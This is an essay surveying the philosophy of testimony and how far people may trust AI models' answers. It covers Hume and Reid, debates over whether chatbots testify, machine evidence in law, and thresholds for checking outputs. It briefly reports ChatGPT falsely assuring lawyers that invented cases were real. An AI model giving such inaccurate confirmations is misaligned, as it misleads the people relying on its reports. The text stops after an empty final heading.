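# Testimony versus checkable evidence when people rely on AI outputs

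## Taking a model's word and checking its evidence

People ask AI models for medical advice, contract summaries, computer programs and proofs of theorems. They can take the model's word for the answer, or check something that came with it, such as a quotation, a test or a proof. For centuries, philosophers have studied reliance on what others say under the name of testimony. They have mostly considered human speakers, and they disagree about when a listener may believe a speaker without checking.

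A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong used two imaginary posts to contrast testimony with checkable evidence, in response to *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer TsviBT. One post is a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture. The other collects first-person accounts of how human rights abuses happened, from interviews with Vietnam War veterans in nursing homes. If a language model turned out to have produced both, the commenter argued, the number would still be as valuable but the accounts would be worthless, regardless of whether readers could tell that a model wrote them.

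The Collatz conjecture is the claim that anyone who starts from a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and keeps repeating this, will always arrive at 1. From 12 the sequence runs 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A number refutes the conjecture if its sequence falls into a loop that leaves out 1, and a computer can show this by applying the rule until an earlier value comes round again. Mathematicians have ruled out short loops, so the run would take hundreds of billions of steps, but none of them calls for judgement. The length of the number is no obstacle either: Elsenhans, in *Numerical Verification of the Collatz Conjecture for Billion Digit Random Numbers*, describes an algorithm that follows numbers of a billion digits on a standard PC. (A number whose sequence grew forever would also refute the conjecture, but no finite run could show it.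 The commenter sensibly stipulated a number that is "easily verifiable".)

That procedure works regardless of where the number came from, but a reader of the veterans' accounts has no such procedure. The accounts matter because particular people were there, remember what happened and agreed to talk. Without those people, the accounts would be no more than plausible stories.

### Terms

Six terms recur in any discussion of believing and checking.

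- *Testimony* is a statement offered as true, which the hearer believes because of who or what said it. A model answers that a medicine is safe during pregnancy, and the user believes it because this model has usually been right. (Whether a model can testify in the full sense is in dispute.)
- *Checkable evidence* is material that supports a claim and that the recipient can test without trusting whoever supplied it. A model answers that 8,633 is not a prime number and gives the factors 89 and 97, which anyone can multiply.
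- An *artifact* is a concrete item of checkable evidence delivered with an answer: a quotation with its source, a program, a test result, a formal proof. A model answers that a tenant may leave early and pastes in the clause of the lease that allows it.
- *Verification cost* is the time, money and skill that a check takes. Multiplying 89 by 97 takes seconds, while checking a model's summary of a 400-page medical file takes a day and a medical training.
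- *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence (how sure a model says it is, in a number or in words) and how often the answers are right. If a model attaches "80%" to a hundred answers and eighty are correct, it is well calibrated at that level.
- *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model with the hundred answers has none: it attached the same 80% to the eighty right ones and the twenty wrong ones, so the figure gives a user no help in telling them apart.

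### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusting its internal numbers to make the token that followed more probable. They then train it further on answers that people or automatic checks have scored. To answer a question, the program computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. No step in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. The answers are often true anyway, because the training text contains many true sentences and the later training rewards correct answers. But when little has been written about a fact, such as a minor official's birthday, the most probable tokens still form a confident sentence with a date in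 the right format. The training text contains millions of sentences of that form, but perhaps only one, or none, that states that fact. Many current systems also search the web or run programs before they answer. This adds better material to the text that the model continues, though the answer can still misstate it.

TsviBT encountered this result when asking models about reproductive biology. The models of 2025 often produced summaries that were misleading, out of date or false, whereas a person with no reason to show off will generally admit to not knowing the answer to a specialised question. This is one user's impression from one field, but it is consistent with the mechanism.

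### When a hearer may believe a speaker

*Testimony* (2018), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies the term to every case in which someone forms a belief from what others have told them, whether in a newspaper report, a doctor's diagnosis or a stranger's directions. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that people gain knowledge this way, but they disagree about how and when.

Philosophers also differ over what counts as testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, C. A. J. Coady gave a strict definition in 1992. The statement must be evidence for what it states, and the speaker must offer it as such. The speaker must also have the competence or credentials to make the statement truly, and it must bear on an open question for people who need evidence about it. Critics replied that a known crank who says humans spontaneously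 combust all the time is still giving testimony, even if it is bad testimony. Elizabeth Fricker therefore drops all restrictions on the subject and on what the speaker knows about it. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two senses of testimony. A speaker testifies by reasonably intending to convey information through the content of what they communicate. Something is testimony for a hearer if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey information in that way, whatever the speaker intended. A definition based on why the hearer believes is closest to Lackey's second sense.

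Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, which must not ultimately rest on other testimony, and must have no unanswered reason for doubt. The name comes from the idea that testimony reduces to more familiar sources of knowledge. The hearer perceives that someone said something, remembers how such reports have turned out before, and infers that this one is probably true. David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), traced our confidence in witnesses to "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". He argued that we know only from experience that people mostly have decent memories, incline towards truth and feel shame when caught in a lie.

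Trust in testimony comes in degrees. For Hume, a hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other support only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one support a fairly strong one. A sensible hearer trusts witnesses less if they contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too forcefully. The more unusual the reported fact, the less credible the report. For example, computers have tried every starting value up to about two thousand billion billion without finding an exception to the Collatz conjecture, so people would rightly doubt even an honest mathematician who announced one without giving the number. If the mathematician gave the number, nobody would have to take the claim on trust.

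Global reductionists require the hearer to have reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, and critics argue that nobody could collect such reasons without reasoning in a circle. A hearer who asks Bill to confirm what Alice said must then ask Carly whether Bill is trustworthy, and checking Carly's word means going back to Alice or Bill or asking a fourth person and then a fifth. Checking everything first-hand would avoid the circle, but as Coady objected, nobody has time to confirm more than a small fraction of what they have heard about history, medicine or biology. Fricker objects that testimony is too mixed a category to have one reliability, since friends who are nearly infallible about what music they like may be very unreliable about politics.

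Local reductionists such as Fricker ask for less. They require the hearer to have reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. If a friend has announced a new puppy several times, and each time the hearer went round and saw the puppy, the hearer has observed the friend's track record directly, so the justification isn't circular. On this account, reasons for trusting a speaker come from past checks. The standard objection is that even this asks too much. Three-year-olds learn from their parents having confirmed very little, and a tourist who asks a stranger for directions to the hotel seems entitled to believe the answer. Contested evidence from social psychology also suggests that people are poor at spotting false statements, which would leave adults with fewer good reasons for trust than they think.

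Non-reductionists, by contrast, hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what someone says and loses it only when there is reason for doubt. The view goes back to Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, who compared testimony with the senses. We trust our eyes without first proving them reliable, and Reid thought we should treat other people's words the same way. According to *Reid on Testimony and Perception*, he granted that testimony is fallible but replied that all our faculties are. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* adds his observation that the tendency to believe is unlimited in children and that people learn to resist it as they grow up. Coady and Tyler Burge defend modern versions of the view. In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2018) sets out Burge's Acceptance Principle, under which a person may accept any intelligible statement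 that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge argues that this entitlement has a basis independent of experience, which Hume denied. Graham raises three doubts about Burge's argument.

Critics object that non-reductionism permits gullibility. Fricker imagines a reader who comes across a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website and has no reason to disbelieve it. In Lackey's case, someone sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which says that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no evidence against the report but, having never met an alien before, also has no evidence that such reports are ever true, sincere or even in English. Believing the report seems irrational, yet a bare presumptive right to believe testimony would allow it.

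The tourist and the blog reader both appear to have no special reason to trust their source and none to doubt it, yet most people would accept the tourist's belief and not the blog reader's. Tim Kenyon (2013), defending the reductionist side, argues that a hearer who knows almost nothing about a speaker can still draw on the context, and this seems to be the best explanation of the difference. The tourist can see that the stranger in the street is a person, probably local, with nothing to gain from sending a visitor the wrong way. The blog reader has no such information about the anonymous page. If that is right, very few hearers ever believe without any grounds, and the disagreement is over how strong the grounds have to be. Several philosophers take intermediate positions. Fricker at one point required positive reasons of adults but not of small children. Lackey requires only that the hearer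 have enough reason to make belief not irrational, but also that the speaker in fact be reliable.

### What justifies the belief

Even when everyone agrees that a hearer was right to believe what they were told, they disagree about what justified the belief. For reductionists, the justification comes from the hearer's own inference, but on three other accounts it comes from something else.

Burge and David Owens hold that the speaker's evidence passes to the hearer. In Owens's example, someone proves a theorem and tells a friend the result. On this inheritance view, the friend's belief rests on the proof, even though the friend never sees it. Nick Leonard (2018) describes a case that poses a problem for this view. Two detectives are investigating a theft of curry from a restaurant. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, Doris has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone, and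 each tells a third person only that there was exactly one thief. The third person is justified in believing this. But someone who had inherited both detectives' evidence would have strong evidence against both Steph and Seth, which together does not support the claim that there was exactly one thief.

According to the assurance view, which Edward Hinchman and Richard Moran defend, a speaker who tells somebody something invites trust and vouches for its truth, and this guarantee justifies the listener's belief. The view's defenders deny that the guarantee is evidence. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there, whether or not they meant to leave it, while an assurance counts only because the speaker intended it to. Lackey replies with the case of Evelyn, who overhears a friend telling you that the shop is open. Nobody has assured Evelyn of anything, yet if she knows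 as much about the friend as you do, her belief seems exactly as good as yours. The assurance may well explain why only you could complain if the friend lied, but it is harder to see how it makes the belief more likely to be true.

Reliabilists hold that a belief's justification depends on the process that produced it. If the speaker is usually right about such things, and the hearer is good at noticing when a speaker is lying or doesn't know the subject, the belief is justified even if neither of them can defend it. Sanford Goldberg uses an example to show why the speaker's part in this process matters. Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable, and believes him when he says that Barney spent the day at a conference. In one version, Fred knows this. In another, he has uncharacteristically made it up, and it happens to be true. Wilma's thinking is the same in both versions, but she seems to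 know where Barney was only in the first.

Reliabilism has trouble with cases in which the hearer cannot tell a reliable speaker from an unreliable one. For example, Rebecca, who is reliable, reports that traffic is bad on one motorway, and Umar, who is not, reports that another is clear. A reliabilist who considers only the speaker's track record and the hearer's ability to judge sincerity must conclude that the hearer is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, even though the hearer has no reason to trust one more than the other. Some philosophers respond by combining accounts, so that both the speaker's actual reliability and the hearer's reasons count, but it remains open whether these combinations work.

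### A difference of degree

Testimony and checkable evidence are two ends of a scale. Suppose a model says that a certain drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a journal article. The reader finds the article and reads the sentence. This confirms, without any trust in the model, that the article exists and contains the claim, but not that the drug works. For that, the reader now relies on the people who ran the trial to have counted the strokes honestly and reported all of them. Relying on them instead of the model is often a good trade, since researchers have names, colleagues and reputations to lose. Checking the raw data or repeating the trial would reduce the trust needed further, but each step takes much more work. Even at the checkable end of the scale, where a claim about a number can be tested by applying the Collatz rule, the reader has to trust the computer and the program. But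 anyone can repeat the run on another machine with their own program, and can pass the number on to someone else without vouching for it.

A citation can also make support look broader than it is. TsviBT gives the case of David, who concludes that people should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. Carol and Bob are both repeating what Eve told them. David seems to have two independent sources but has only one, and he can discover this only by tracing each claim back to its origin. A statement's *provenance* is a record of which source or step each part of it came from. That record would show David that both claims came from Eve, though he would still have to decide whether to believe her.

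Most writing mixes testimony with evidence that readers can check. The commenter who proposed the Collatz number and veterans examples placed a real LessWrong post between them, an essay that a member named Buck had written with help from a language model. Much of the essay was argument, which readers could judge for themselves. But it also included claims they couldn't check, such as Buck's recollection that unsupervised time online as a teenager had been "basically great for me", and these belong near the veterans example. Buck then published the draft he had written before using the model, and it contained the recollection word for word. This showed that the statement was his, but readers still had only his word for what his teenage years were like.

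## What a model's word is worth

Readers of Buck's essay knew whose teenage years it described, but when a chatbot answers a question, it is not obvious that anybody has told the user anything. If testimony is defined only by why the hearer believes it, the answer counts as testimony as soon as someone accepts it because it came from the model. Many philosophers require more of a testifier, but they disagree about what a model lacks.

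### Whether a model can testify

Sparrow and Flenady argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that only someone who can answer for a statement can testify. They start from the widely shared view that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, the blame must fall on a human, but sometimes no human had enough control over the weapon to deserve it. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. Sparrow and Flenady combine it with the American philosopher Robert Brandom's theory that people take on commitments when they assert something. Someone who says that a pipe is pure copper must also accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, and give reasons if challenged. An assertion is therefore an act for which the speaker is responsible. They conclude that there is also a testimony gap, because a machine that cannot be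 responsible for anything cannot assert anything, so its output is not testimony.

Brandom describes a parrot that has learned to squawk "Rawk! That is red!" reliably in front of red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as an engineer can infer something from a photocell. When a person makes the same remark, the listener can also use its content as a premise, ask for reasons, and hold the speaker to what follows. Sparrow and Flenady class AI output with the squawk. They think it can justify a belief only if some person vouches for it, and that person remains answerable if it turns out to be wrong. They also think it is unjust to hold someone responsible who has no means of checking the machine, such as a doctor who must sign off diagnoses that nobody can explain.

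If a parrot's reliable squawk supports the belief that something red is nearby, a reliable model supports an ordinary user's belief that its answers are true, whether or not it has asserted them. Sparrow and Flenady accept something close to this. They allow that it may be enough for a person with a record of sound judgement to have watched the machine perform reliably over time. Part of their case has weakened. They doubt that ChatGPT has the concept of red partly because it cannot stop at a red light, but driverless cars do stop at red lights, and language models now operate software on people's behalf. Their argument now has to rest on the claim about responsibility, which still looks sound because nobody can sue a model or make it ashamed.

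An argument from sincerity leads to the same conclusion. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, treat testimony as a human institution in which people who deceive others lose their standing. They draw on Bernard Williams's 1973 argument that a person can assert something they don't believe, whereas a machine whose output departs from its internal state has broken down. Williams's description of machines fits a speedometer better than a language model, which will write a false statement on request and label it false in its next reply without malfunctioning.

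TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* focuses more on reputation. People keep an informal record of whom to trust about what, perhaps one friend about mathematics and another about handling emotions, and they adjust it as statements turn out right or wrong. This works only if speakers stake something on what they assert and will take follow-up questions, as a witness does under cross-examination. A sentence from a model, TsviBT writes, is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Someone who posts a model's text and then disowns it when it proves false is falsifying the record.

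Several commenters disagreed. One thought anyone who had used the models could see mental states behind the words, and expected the dispute to be about definitions, like a dispute over whether planes really fly. TsviBT replied that models may well have the states needed for grammar or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but lack the deeper ones that generate new concepts. Another commenter rejected the claim that no mind is investigating anything, saying that OpenAI's GPT-5, given a hard scientific task, had written code and corrected itself, and had failed only to learn from the exchange. Others thought the nature of models didn't matter. One wrote that even if models have minds, their text is still not *your* testimony. Another noted that much the same would apply to anyone who hired a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft.

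This last group seems to have found the essay's most durable idea, a rule for people who pass text on to others. *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* (Srivastava, 2025) raises a similar worry about accountability and proposes a network that records which people and which models contributed to a text. Neither the rule nor the network settles whether a user who asks a model something in private should believe the reply.

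### A third category, or none

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, agrees that models do not testify. He argues that most theories of testimony require a testifier to have intentions, to be open to blame, and to be a proper object of trust, and that under these theories only people meet those conditions. Elizabeth Fricker accordingly calls automated railway announcements fake testimony. But Freiman also denies that the user is reading an instrument. Theories of instruments explain how a driver infers from a fuel gauge that the tank is half full. They cover the reliability of the gauge and of the driver's eyesight, but barely address sentences. He therefore proposes *technology-based belief* for cases where a nonhuman source delivers content in natural language.

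Christopher Green sees no need for a new category. He counts a person's sentence and a machine's identical sentence both as testimony if the hearer understands them with the same abilities and has the same experience in doing so. Freiman objects that this would credit machines with intentions and make them objects of trust, which conflicts with accepted views in the field. This objection is a reason to reserve the word "testimony" for people, but it does not show that someone who hears the sentence from a machine is worse informed.

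Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that Freiman's category does not explain when a technology-based belief is justified. He proposes looking at how the recipient treats the source, regardless of what the source is. A user who takes an answer at face value treats the model as a testifier, while one who infers something else from the answer treats the model as an instrument. Someone who keeps a clock ten minutes fast does the latter when they see 1:55 and conclude that it is 1:45. People can also treat human speakers as instruments. Iizuka imagines a man who sees all colours reversed and reports that the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him for long enough can learn from this report that the sky is blue.

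Iizuka gives an example from translating philosophy into Japanese. ChatGPT often translated "defeat", a technical term for what happens when new evidence undermines a belief, with a word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. A translator who knows about this error can correct it every time. The source therefore need not be right, as long as its errors follow a stable pattern. This approach suits models better than people, because a user can ask a model the same question twenty times to learn its error patterns without bothering anyone, and millions of users can share what they find.

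Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that revising the categories helps much. He suggests reserving "testimony" for people and reasoning about AI systems *as if* they were testifiers, much as scientists reason with a model that resembles its target in the relevant respects. This seems the most useful approach, because the questions about reliability that arise for human speakers also arise for AI models, whichever label we use.

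### Magnus's five strategies

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, asks whether a chatbot's answer deserves belief without confirmation from elsewhere. His standard for belief is modest. When a shop's website lists a product as out of stock, he believes it and plans accordingly. He goes through five ways people judge unfamiliar claims online and concludes that only half of one of them works.

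People often accept a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus denies that a chatbot could be one, because it produces text with no concern for the truth. Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call such talk bullshit, as distinct from lying, in which the speaker has the truth in mind but says something else. Magnus argues that chatbots lack this concern because they model discourse and have no model of the world it is about. He compares them to a program that has learned chess from game records mixed with commentary and gossip. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer.

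Readers also judge a claim by the style it is written in. People usually pick up some physics while learning to write like physicists, so an expert style is some evidence of knowledge. This link doesn't hold for chatbots, because training on expert prose gives them the style whether or not the content is right.

Readers can reject some chatbot answers because they are implausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which only a handful of philosophy papers mention by that name. One answer said it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows only the thesis's name can see that two of those are wrong. But Magnus thinks a chatbot's answer does not deserve belief just because it is plausible. We accept plausible claims from people who sincerely assert them and give less weight to guesses, but a chatbot's wording does not reliably distinguish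 the two.

A more careful reader tests a source on familiar topics and, if it does well, trusts it on others. (Magnus calls this calibration, though it has nothing to do with stated confidence.) This makes sense for an ordinary reference book, since it would be a coincidence if the book became unreliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ran out. ChatGPT, however, gave good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic close to the thesis, and terrible ones about the thesis itself. The test even did harm, because ChatGPT answered that it had no information when Magnus asked about the thesis first, but produced several paragraphs when he had already been asking about inductive risk.

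The last strategy is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking a second chatbot, or asking the same one again, adds little. In 2023, a US judge fined lawyers for citing invented cases. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. Magnus sees no reason to start with the chatbot if the user is going to consult conventional sources as well.

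Iizuka is more hopeful about users' ability to filter what they read, and has a simple model of it. Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are true, and *b* the probability that the user judges an answer correctly, by accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Of the answers that the user accepts, the share that are true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are true and the user judges 90% of them correctly (*b* = 90%). The user accepts 54 true answers and 4 false ones, so about 93% of the resulting beliefs are true, compared with 60% of the answers. If *b* is 60%, about 69% of the beliefs are true, and if the user does no better than a coin toss, the share stays at 60%. Magnus's remarks on style are a reason to expect a low *b* on unfamiliar subjects, where readers have little to judge by except how an answer is written. Iizuka himself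 warns that people who unconsciously treat a chatbot as a person may apply filters they developed for people.

### The argument against newer models

Magnus's example worked on ChatGPT 3.5 until the end of 2023, but his premise that chatbots have no model of the world was contestable even then. He discusses an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on written records of Othello games and found evidence that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus answers that a chatbot trained on all kinds of text would have, at best, a virtual board inside its model of discourse, and that other associations could always disturb it. This is a good explanation of why errors occur, but it does not rule out that the representation is of the board. For a user, the important question is how often such disturbances happen.

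The premise is harder to defend for the models of 2026. They can complete long programming tasks and produce working software, which fluent wording alone could not achieve. Because their training rewards correct answers, it is also misleading to call their output indifferent to truth, even if the models themselves care about nothing. Many current systems also run the ordinary database searches that Magnus recommended to anyone who wants real citations, so they no longer have only a map of discourse to draw on.

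His observation about uneven performance has held up better. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) still describes a "jagged frontier", where a model performs impressively on one task and fails unexpectedly on the next. A model's success on familiar tasks is therefore still weak evidence that it will succeed on unfamiliar ones.

Magnus also argues that nobody can usefully state how reliable chatbots are, because the rate of false answers varies with the product, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers change their systems without notice. This is a sound objection to a single figure for all chatbots, but as Fricker pointed out, human testimony has no single reliability either. A figure for one version of one model, on one kind of task, with one form of question, is meaningful, and anyone with a set of questions with known answers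 can measure it.

### Whether a model is like an expert

Patients rarely understand how a specialist reaches a diagnosis, and they are often right to accept it anyway. Some philosophers infer that people can defer to an opaque AI system in the same way. Éloïse Boisseau disputes this in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, a 2026 paper listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. She denies that experts and AI systems are black boxes of the same kind, to which a layperson owes the same blind trust. One clear difference is that other specialists can usually follow what a specialist did, whereas there may be nobody who understands everything a neural network has picked up from its training data.

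Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau has mistaken the purpose of the analogy. They argue that its defenders need to show only that an AI system can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also deny that "scientific instrument" and "expert" exclude each other, and regard AI as a new case that may fall under both. Distinguishing expertise from authority helps answer an earlier objection in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), which argues that high predictive accuracy cannot make a system an expert because expertise requires understanding. A user can accept this and still have good reason to prefer the system's prediction to a guess.

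In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers the view that users should replace their own reasons with the output of a demonstrably superior system instead of weighing the two together. The view has some merit. If a system is right 95% of the time and the user 70%, a user who overrules it on a hunch will usually make things worse. But Lange finds that the standard objections to such deference, including that it is uncritical and entrenches errors, are stronger against AI than against human authorities, because AI systems are opaque and their authority reinforces itself. Users may also know things that the system does not. A patient who remembers a bad reaction to penicillin should not ignore it because an accurate system with no record of the reaction recommended the drug.

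Two frameworks from 2026 propose what an AI system would need to be trustworthy. Karnatak and colleagues start with two qualities that philosophers look for in human testifiers, competence and responsiveness to the audience. From these they derive three conditions for AI, without assuming that it has beliefs.

- Competence includes a grasp of its own limits, so a system should indicate when an answer needs checking and what the user should do about it. It should keep doing so when the user pushes for confirmation. A system can be accurate and fail this condition by overstating its certainty.
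- Users must be able to see which evidence supports which claim, and to challenge the answer. A list of citations is not enough.
- The system must not discount the knowledge and experience of the people it serves.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, proposes a similar list: demonstrated competence, falsifiability and intellectually virtuous behaviour.

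Karnatak and colleagues hold that all three of their conditions are necessary, which seems too strong as a general rule. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a paper in the journal Synthese, gives a counterexample from biology. Scientists rely on AlphaFold2 to predict the shapes of proteins, although nobody can fully explain how it does so. According to the paper, they are entitled to rely on it if trustworthy researchers have compellingly established by testing that it is reliable in the relevant context. The three conditions make more sense for the uses Karnatak and colleagues have in mind, which are open-ended answers in high-stakes professional work such as law and medicine. No test set covers everything a lawyer might ask, so lawyers need a way to inspect the particular answer where they have no test results to rely on.

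### Machine statements in law

Courts have faced a version of this problem for decades with breath-alcohol readings and DNA software. In US federal courts, the hearsay rule generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them as true, partly because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker. The rule applies only to statements by persons, so it does not cover machine output. Andrea Roth, a legal scholar, argues in "Machine Testimony" (Yale Law Journal, 2017) that this leaves a gap in the law, because a machine's statement can be false or misleading as a result of its design, a fault or bad input, and jurors who rely on it are relying on the machine's credibility. She suggests safeguards suited to machines, such as access to the software for testing before trial.

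In August 2025, a committee of the US federal judiciary published a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment. The draft covers machine output that a party presents without an expert witness, where a human giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. The court could admit the output only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. It is not in force. It would still need the Supreme Court's approval, and Congress could then block it. Under such a rule, the party relying on the output would have to show that it was reliable, and the judge would not have to decide whether a machine can testify.

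The testimony gap has a practical counterpart in the separate legal question of who must answer for a false output. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects US online services from liability as publishers of information that others provide. An analysis on Lawfare, a site about law and security, explains that this protection fits poorly when the service generates the text itself. At the time, no court had decided whether it covers chatbots, and the legislators who wrote the law have said that it should not. If courts agree with them, companies will have more to lose from false answers, and users will have somewhat better reason to expect care.

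### A record on the task at hand

A user can treat a model's record of past checks as a reason to believe it without waiting for courts or philosophers to agree. Local reductionists already accept such checks as reasons to believe a speaker, and their view doesn't require the speaker to be human. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record can justify trust in a system that nobody can explain. Baron thinks it can, while Fan thinks opacity rules it out. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Those who reserve "trust" for relations between people can call the attitude "reliance", and the record supports the belief just as well.

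How much a model's word is worth depends on how many of its answers someone has checked, and how. Suppose a letting agent uses a model to extract notice periods from leases, picks 30 leases at random, reads them, and finds every answer correct. The agent can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 10%, because a model that got one lease in ten wrong would still get all 30 right about 4% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 leases without a mistake. The agent could instead rely on someone else's published test, which takes less work but means taking the testers' word for it.

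The record covers notice periods in leases like those the agent sampled. It is very little help in judging whether the model is right about a court enforcing an unusual break clause, even though the model will answer that question just as fluently. The record also stops applying when the developer replaces the model, as Magnus's point about moving targets implies. The agent can then run the new version on the 30 leases whose answers are already known, which takes minutes.

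## Deciding whether to accept an answer or check it

A record like the letting agent's gives an estimate of how often a model is right about one kind of question. How often it needs to be right before someone can skip the check depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to catch.

Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, *c* the cost of checking, and *s* the share of wrong answers that the check catches. Someone who accepts the answer unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Someone who checks first pays *c*, and still loses *L* if the answer is wrong and the check misses it, which adds (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*L*. Assuming for now that the check never fails a right answer, checking is worthwhile when

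(1 − *p*)*sL* > *c*,

or, put another way, when *p* is below the threshold

*p*\* = 1 − *c*/(*sL*).

Suppose a check takes £20 of someone's time, a wrong answer costs £1,000, and the check catches 90% of wrong answers. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance that the answer is right is below 1 − 20/900, or about 97.8%. If the answer really has a 99% chance of being right, checking prevents an average loss of £9 and costs £20, so the user should accept the answer. But if the model labels its answers 99% likely to be right and only 90% of them are, checking prevents an average loss of £90, and a user who believed the label would skip a check worth more than four times its cost.

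A passed check raises *p*. Out of 100 answers of which 90 are right, this check passes the 90 and one of the ten wrong ones, so 90 of the 91 that pass are right, or 98.9%. That is above the threshold, so a second check that takes as much effort isn't worth doing. The second check would also have to catch errors that the first one missed, and someone who has misread a clause once may well misread it again. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) extends this reasoning to a person who puts a series of checks to a model. The person keeps a score that starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by the highest chance that the check would pass a false claim, including through the person's own mistakes. Two checks that each pass at most one false claim in ten bring the score to 100. A person who accepts only when the score reaches 100 will accept a false claim at most 1% of the time,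 however the model adapts its answers.

The same arithmetic helps in choosing between checks. According to *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a stronger check is worth using when its extra cost is less than the extra expected loss it prevents. In the example with *p* at 90%, a specialist who caught 99% of errors for £60 would cost another £40 but prevent only another £9 of expected loss.

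A check is also worthless if no result would change what the user does next. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven AI models had to decide whether to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios, and many tests had no value because they could not affect the next decision. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models ran it.

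### False alarms

Real checks sometimes fail right answers. Let *f* be the share of right answers that the check wrongly fails, and *b* the value of acting on a right one, which the user loses by discarding it. The threshold becomes

*p*\* = (*sL* − *c*)/(*sL* + *fb*),

which reduces to the earlier formula when *f* is zero. If the £20 check fails 10% of right answers and a right answer is worth £400, the threshold drops from 97.8% to 93.6%. An answer with a 95% chance of being right was worth checking before, but now the user does better to accept it, because the check would throw away too many good answers.

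Doctors have used this kind of calculation for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) give a formula for the upper threshold that matches the one above if treating a patient replaces acting on an answer. They trace the idea to 1884, when Peirce calculated the average profit from predicting tornadoes. In the £20 example, Böttcher and Felder's lower threshold is about 26%, below which the user should discard the answer without paying to check it.

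Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, arrive at two thresholds for AI output as well. They combine a score that takes little effort to obtain, such as how consistently a model gives the same answer, with a more demanding check, such as human inspection. If the score is well calibrated, the best policy is to reject answers with low scores, accept those with high scores, and use the more demanding check for those in between. A score saves the most work when it is often close to 0 or 1. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, gives its users the same three options but limited effort, so checking one item leaves less for the next.

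False alarms cause the most trouble where errors are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 citations are fabricated, and a checker catches 90% of the fabricated ones but flags 10% of the real ones. It flags 18 fabricated citations and 98 real ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates citation-checking tools, concludes that using a language model for this is worthwhile only where errors are common or a person reviews the flags. Automatic correction carries a similar risk. In the experiments in *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), running a verification step on every maths answer turned some right answers wrong. Running it only on selected answers avoided this.

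A failed check is often best treated as a reason to look again. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines whether numbers in papers by AI research agents can be traced to the experiments behind them. An automatic checker could certify 23% of the claims, with over 90% precision. Most of the others were traceable too, so the paper recommends sending uncertified claims to a person instead of counting them as failures.

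### How long to keep checking

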